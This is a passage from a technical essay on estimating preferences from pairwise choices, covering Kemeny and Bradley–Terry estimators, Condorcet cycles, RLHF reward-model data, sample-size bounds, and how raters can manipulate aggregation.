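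The adaptive strategies save questions by using the triangle inequality, which lets answers about two pairs narrow the range for a third. A single person's error-prone choices may violate this inequality, as in the three-option example. Without it, asking about every pair equally often gives the best guarantee in that framework. Sorting needs fewer questions because it assumes that the person has a transitive ranking and a fixed margin on every pair. If the person's majority choices form a cycle, sorting will still return a ranking, and the analyst may never ask the question that would reveal the cycle.

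## Learning people's preferences from comparisons

Chambers and colleagues had in mind data from laboratory experiments, large surveys and legislators' votes. Another source is now reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models in which raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which is a utility function that gives every answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers with high scores. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

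The table shows how plausible the conditions for convergence are for each source.

| Condition | Laboratory and survey choices | Legislators' votes | Ratings of model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stable preference | plausible for one person over a short time | doubtful over a long career | false if raters disagree and the developer pools them |
| Errors in the minority | plausible for simple options | false when legislators vote tactically | false where most raters share a bias |
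| Wide sampling | up to the analyst | no, since party leaders pick the bills | only answers that models happen to write |
| Independence | plausible with questions in random order | no, since many bills are linked | no, since both answers share a prompt |
| Class contains the truth | plausible for broad classes, such as "more is better" | depends on the model of politics | unknown |

### Do people keep the same preference?

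Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions of 60 questions within two weeks, and six of the questions came up twice in every session. Depending on the question, an average of 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from their more frequent answer. The share was higher for questions with more trade-offs.

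Like the reversal rates for gambles, these figures cannot show that errors are in the minority. They also understate the noise, since someone who answered the same question six times by tossing a coin would go against their more frequent answer only 34% of the time on average.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models' predictions agreed. If people had fixed preferences and made independent mistakes, the gap between sessions wouldn't matter, so some preferences probably changed. Some people came to consider fewer features of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random.

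The Kemeny-minimising estimator fits a single ordering to all of a person's choices, so if their preferences change, it counts choices that reflect a different preference as mistakes. Suppose a person cares most about waiting time in the first two sessions and about children in the next three, and errs on 10% of questions throughout. On pairs where the two preferences conflict, 58% of all their choices agree with the later preference, so the estimate converges to the later preference as the number of questions per session grows. If the change had come one session later, the estimate would converge to the earlier preference instead. An analyst who expects preferences to change can drop old answers, but then has fewer left to average out the noise.

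Some choices may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on the context, to choices with no preference behind them. If raters without a preference tend to pick the answer on the left, the analyst can turn this into harmless noise by placing the answers at random. But if they tend to pick the longer answer, the estimate will imply that they value length.

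### Sampling and independence

In RLHF, both answers respond to the same prompt, so they are not independent draws, and people never compare a poem with an explanation of tax law. The choices therefore determine the scores only up to a separate constant for each prompt. This is enough to pick the best answer to a given prompt, but not to tell whether the model's poems are better than its tax advice.

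Raters also see only the answers existing models write. After training, a language model may produce answers unlike any the raters compared, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The reward model then has to score answers of a kind that almost never came up in the data, and predicting past choices well doesn't guarantee that it will score these accurately.

A further, formal problem is that no preference over texts is locally strict, because texts are isolated points. Developers usually represent each answer by a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and many score the answer by a weighted sum of these numbers. Finding the weights that contradict the fewest choices is then Manski's maximum score problem.

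*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes preference data as noisy, subjective and adaptively collected. Adaptive collection changes how often each pair is compared, but the better option can still win most of the time on every pair. Correlated mistakes are more harmful than adaptive collection. If 200 raters answer 50 questions each, and the correlation between a rater's mistakes on any two questions is 0.1, the overall error rate in the 10,000 answers varies as much from sample to sample as it would in about 1,700 independent answers.

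### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers a, b and c in the orders abc, bca and cab, and nobody makes mistakes. Two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. Each person's preferences are transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. If the analyst asks about every pair equally often, the ordering abc contradicts a third of the choices on each of {a, b} and {b, c} and two thirds on {a, c}, or 4/9 overall. The orderings bca and cab also contradict 4/9, and the other three contradict 5/9.

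With uneven sampling, an ordering that goes against only one majority contradicts

1/3 + w/3

of the choices, where w is the share of questions about that pair. The best ordering therefore gives up the majority that the analyst asked about least. If 20% of questions are about {a, c} and 40% about each of the other pairs, abc contradicts 40% of choices, and bca and cab contradict 47%. If {a, b} is the rare pair instead, the estimate is bca, and a drops from first place to last although nobody's preference is different.

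*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies how likely such cycles are when raters' rankings are random. With m answers and at least three raters, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂m) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. With three raters and three answers, the probability is only 5.6%, but 100 answers contain 161,700 sets of three, any of which could form a cycle. Real raters agree more than random ones, which should make cycles rarer.

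If the majorities do form an ordering, pooling works better. As long as the analyst assigns questions to people at random, the pooled answers are equivalent to those of one person who has the majority's preferences and makes a "mistake" whenever someone in the minority answers. The estimate then converges to the majority's ordering if P contains it. Whether that ordering is a good target is a separate question. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that disagreement can come from ambiguity or different values instead of noise, including the PRISM study, in which the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries varied with the person and the context.

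Most datasets have too few answers per item to distinguish noise from disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses a collection of hateful and offensive posts with three annotators each, and notes that a 2–1 split might mean only that one annotator misread the post. If all annotators hold the same view and each errs 10% of the time, 27% of posts get a split vote, the same share as if nobody errs and 10% of people hold the opposite view. Asking the same people again would separate the two cases, because annotators who err 10% of the time give two different answers to 18% of repeated questions, while annotators who never err always give the same answer.

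*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences among raters, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers. For example, suppose half of one population ranks abc and the other half cba, while in another population all six rankings are equally common. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but asking each person for a full ranking would reveal the difference.

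### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what happens to the Bradley–Terry fit when the model is false. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a rater chooses x over y, and w(x, y) the share of questions about that pair. With unlimited data, the fitted scores r minimise

Σ w(x, y) KL( p(x, y) ‖ s(x, y) ),

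where s(x, y) is the choice probability that the scores imply. KL(p ‖ s) = p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s)) measures how far s is from p.

If some preference in P agrees with every majority, then with unlimited data the Kemeny-minimising estimate does too, however often the analyst asks about each pair. The Bradley–Terry fit has no such guarantee, because it has to match the sizes of the majorities as well as their directions. If no preference in P agrees with every majority, both estimates depend on w. In the example of the three groups, with 20% of questions about {a, c}, the Bradley–Terry fit also ranks the answers abc. It predicts that 58% of people will choose a over c, but 67% choose c.

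In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered the choice probabilities so that no scores could produce them, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 choices, the scores estimated from the choices approached the best-fitting scores, and the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the model was true, the average error at the largest sample size was 2.8 points.

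They also describe a way of collecting data that makes the Bradley–Terry model true, in which one writer produces the chosen answers and another independently produces the rejected ones. An answer's score is then ln(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the first and second writer produce it. An answer that the first writer is three times as likely as the second to produce scores 1.1. But any habit particular to the first writer raises an answer's score, including a harmless one such as opening with a greeting. If someone instead makes the chosen answers by editing the rejected ones, the two are not independent and the model may be false.

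Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled raters' comparisons amounts to a Borda count, as the review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers abc and 40% rank them bca. With equal numbers of questions about each pair, b wins 70% of its comparisons and a wins 60%, so Bradley–Terry puts b first. The Kemeny-minimising estimate is abc, which agrees with the majority on every pair. A developer might still prefer b, because no rater puts it last and 40% put a last.

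Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, compared the two approaches in simulations. Their estimator minimises disagreements for many raters at once. They assume that on any given pair every rater is more likely to choose the better item, although some raters may be much more reliable than others. This rules out the three groups with conflicting rankings. It allows uneven sampling, and if each rater answers one question, the share of misordered pairs is at most of the order of

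m ln m / (n g²)

for m items and n choices, where g is the smallest value of 2q − 1 for any rater and pair.

In one simulation with 100 items and 10,000 choices, raters were right about 80% of the time on items from the same half of the ranking and about 70% of the time on items from different halves. Minimising disagreements put 1.7% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.7% for Bradley–Terry. When the Bradley–Terry model was true, minimising disagreements put 6.5% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3.8% for Bradley–Terry.

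The choice of method matters in real data too. Zhang and Chen ranked 875 tennis players from their matches between 2000 and 2018, and Bradley–Terry and minimising disagreements ordered about a quarter of all pairs of players differently. Bradley–Terry put Andy Roddick fifth, partly because he won five of his nine matches against the top-ranked Novak Djokovic. Minimising disagreements gave fifth place to Lleyton Hewitt, who had better records than Roddick against the next two players on the list.

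### Unanimous raters can lose

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that when scores must be weighted sums of an answer's features, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank answer y above answer x even if everyone prefers x. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out the theorem, which covers a wide range of convex losses besides the logistic one.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use a single rater to explain the problem. In a version with numbers, answer a scores 1 and 0 on two qualities, b scores 0 on both, and c scores −0.1 and 0.1. A rater who gives the qualities weights of 0.2 and 1 ranks a first, c second and b last. Suppose the developer asks about each pair once, the rater makes no mistakes, and the squares of the fitted weights must sum to 1. The fitted Bradley–Terry weights are then about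 0.998 and 0.055, which rank b above c, although the rater prefers c.

The fit goes wrong because a differs so much from b and c. Getting a's two comparisons right by a wide margin reduces the loss more than getting the close comparison of b and c right. A count of contradictions treats all three comparisons equally, and the rater's own weights contradict none of them, so the Kemeny-minimising estimate is acb. With several raters, the weights need no explicit limit, because large differences in score already increase the loss when raters disagree.

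Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem persists if the scores are polynomials of any fixed degree or come from certain simple neural networks. For weighted sums, they also show that, under suitable assumptions, the fit respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions. Even then, it may go against a consistent set of majorities.

Minimising disagreements has the opposite weakness. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that the Kemeny rule finds weights that agree with every majority if such weights exist, but can go against a unanimous preference if they don't. When every pair is sampled equally often, reversing a unanimous pair adds as many disagreements as reversing five pairs with 60% majorities. If the class forces a choice between the unanimous pair and six such majorities, the rule reverses the unanimous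 pair.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues show that when the Bradley–Terry model is true and the class contains the true scores, the number of choices the developer needs depends on the margin and connectivity of the data. The margin is the difference between the true scores of two answers. Connectivity, written κ, measures how well the compared pairs cover the pairs that matter later. For any two candidate score functions, we can divide their mean squared disagreement about score differences on the training pairs by a similar measure for the answers in the test. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all candidates. For a finite list of items, it is zero if the list splits into two parts with no comparisons between them.

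With high probability, the fitted scores put a random test pair in the right order with probability at least

Pr(margin ≥ k) − C / (k²κ)

for any k > 0. The term C depends on how rich the class is and typically shrinks like 1/√n. For a given accuracy, this bound therefore requires a number of choices proportional to 1/(k⁴κ²). Halving the connectivity multiplies it by four, and halving the margins multiplies it by 16. The separation r(η) in Chambers and colleagues' bound combines similar information, since it depends on how often the analyst asks about the pairs on which two preferences differ and how reliably people answer them.

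Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 choices from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instructions from UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
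| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, so they contain few of the comparisons that matter in the test. SHP covers those comparisons better and gives higher accuracy despite its smaller margins. But four datasets are not much evidence, and HH-RLHF has better coverage and larger margins than PKU-SafeRLHF without giving higher accuracy.

### Asking only for the best answer

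Developers often have a language model write N answers to a prompt, ask for the best one, and pair it with a random answer from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that raising N increases the margins but can sharply reduce connectivity.

Their main results are for a simpler scheme in which the rejected answer is a separate draw from the same model. Let F(x) be the share of the model's answers that are no better than x. The Bradley–Terry scores then converge to scores that rank all answers correctly, and the margin between x and y is

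N ln(F(x)/F(y))

plus a term that stays bounded as N grows. If every individual answer is rare, the margin between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is about 0.6 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16.

Connectivity falls as N grows because poor answers rarely win. When the rejected answer comes from the same N answers, a pair contains two answers from the worse half only if all N are from that half. This happens 25% of the time for N = 2 and 0.0015% for N = 16. The lower bound on connectivity therefore shrinks exponentially in N. In the accuracy bound, the estimation error term is proportional to 1/(N²κ), so a larger N helps only until the loss of connectivity outweighs the gain in margin.

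In experiments with simulated scores, a large N worked better for small samples, but from 8,192 pairs onwards N = 2 did at least as well. With real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and a larger N never did worse in the range tested. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when human labels are scarce.

That advice depends on how much work each label takes. They say that a simple tournament finds the best of N answers in about log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 answers takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pairs with N = 16 require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed for 8,192 pairs with N = 2. A large N saves effort only if people can pick the best of many answers at a glance, as they might with images.

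Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, measure how much information is lost when people name only the best option. In each round, a person sees all the items, and an independent random error changes the utility of each one. The errors share the same distribution, which must be log-concave, like the normal or logistic. The difference between two such errors is symmetric around zero, so the general assumption holds. The analyst must know an upper bound s² on the variance of the errors, but not their distribution.

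The goal is a ranking that misorders only items whose utilities differ by less than ε. If the person gives a full ranking in each round, the number of rounds needed is of the order of

s²/ε² × ln(1/δ),

ignoring other logarithmic factors. If they name only the winner, it is of the order of

s²/(P_min ε²) × ln(1/δ),

where P_min is the probability that the item least likely to win does so. In both cases the worst-case lower bound has the same form. With ten items, P_min is at most 0.1, so naming only the winner takes at least about ten times as many rounds. If the weakest item wins once in a thousand rounds, it takes about a thousand times as many. A developer who only wants the best answer can ignore the order at the bottom, but a safety filter that has to tell bad answers from terrible ones cannot.

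### Preferences and errors from behaviour alone

Every guarantee so far assumes some restriction on the mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some restriction is necessary. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. For instance, the planner might produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

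Suppose a person choosing between x and y picks x 80% of the time. They may prefer x and err 20% of the time, or prefer y and err 80% of the time. Likewise, if we reverse the person's whole preference ordering and replace each error probability p with 1 − p, the choice frequencies for all pairs stay the same, so more data cannot tell us which ordering the person holds.

The true account may not be simpler than its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original. In an even simpler account, the person wants to do exactly what they do and always succeeds. A realistic account has to specify each bias and its strength, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will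 pay for chocolate. However, the arguments that the realistic account is more complex are informal, and measured simplicity depends on the programming language.

An AI system that acts on such inferences can fall far short of the best policy. If the planner is unrestricted, then for any policy the system follows, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

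The assumption that errors are in the minority blocks this argument because it rules out the reversed preference, under which the person in the example would choose the worse option 80% of the time. It is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, one that observers cannot derive from the data. It is much weaker than the common assumption that people are noisily rational, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

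The cost is that we will mistake any systematic error for a preference. Suppose people want accurate answers and do not care about length, but raters are easily impressed by long ones. On 80% of questions, they choose the answer with the higher value of

accuracy + ½ × length,

and otherwise they choose the other one. If differences in accuracy and length are independent and have the same normal distribution, the estimate converges to this formula, which ranks 15% of pairs differently from accuracy alone.

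A narrower class P can remove the bias. Suppose raters also care about clarity, and the developer considers only weighted sums of accuracy and clarity. If all the differences are normally distributed and length is unrelated to the other two, the estimate converges to the correct weights and length only adds noise. If accurate answers tend to be longer, some of the bias towards length will show up as extra weight on accuracy. The developer also has to know that length is a bias and not something people value, as they might in a bedtime story. Choices alone cannot settle this, although it would help to see whether raters still favour long answers after checking the facts.

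Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. But those judgements vary between cultures and with the order of the questions, so a developer who relies on them has to decide whose judgements to use.

### Using the bounds in practice

The reward models in the comparison of four datasets used embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so the class of weighted sums has VC dimension 4,096. If raters are right 75% of the time, Massart and Nédélec's bound for a fixed margin suggests that about 160,000 choices are needed to bring the excess disagreement below 5%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The models used 10,000 choices and still predicted between 74% and 82% of the test labels. Real answers probably differ mainly along a few directions in the embedding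 space, which makes the problem easier than the worst case.

The bounds are therefore more useful for comparing ways of collecting data than for choosing a sample size. To measure how well an estimate predicts, a developer can set aside 1,000 randomly chosen ratings and count how many the estimate contradicts. The share of contradicted ratings is accurate to within about three percentage points, whatever the VC dimension. This test does not detect a bias that the raters share, because the ratings set aside have the same bias.

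These bounds don't cover raters who answer strategically. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that raters who know the aggregation rule can influence the result through their labels. In the example where 60% of raters rank abc and 40% rank bca, Bradley–Terry puts b first. If the larger group falsely claims to prefer c to b, b wins only 40% of its comparisons, and a comes first because it wins 60% of its own.

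Raters can also manipulate an estimator that minimises disagreements. Suppose 40% of raters rank abc, 35% bca and 25% cab. If they answer honestly, the estimate is abc, which puts a, the second group's least preferred answer, first. If everyone in that group instead claims to prefer c to b, the majorities form the ordering cab, which puts the group's second choice first. The false answers are consistent, so asking the same questions again would not expose them.
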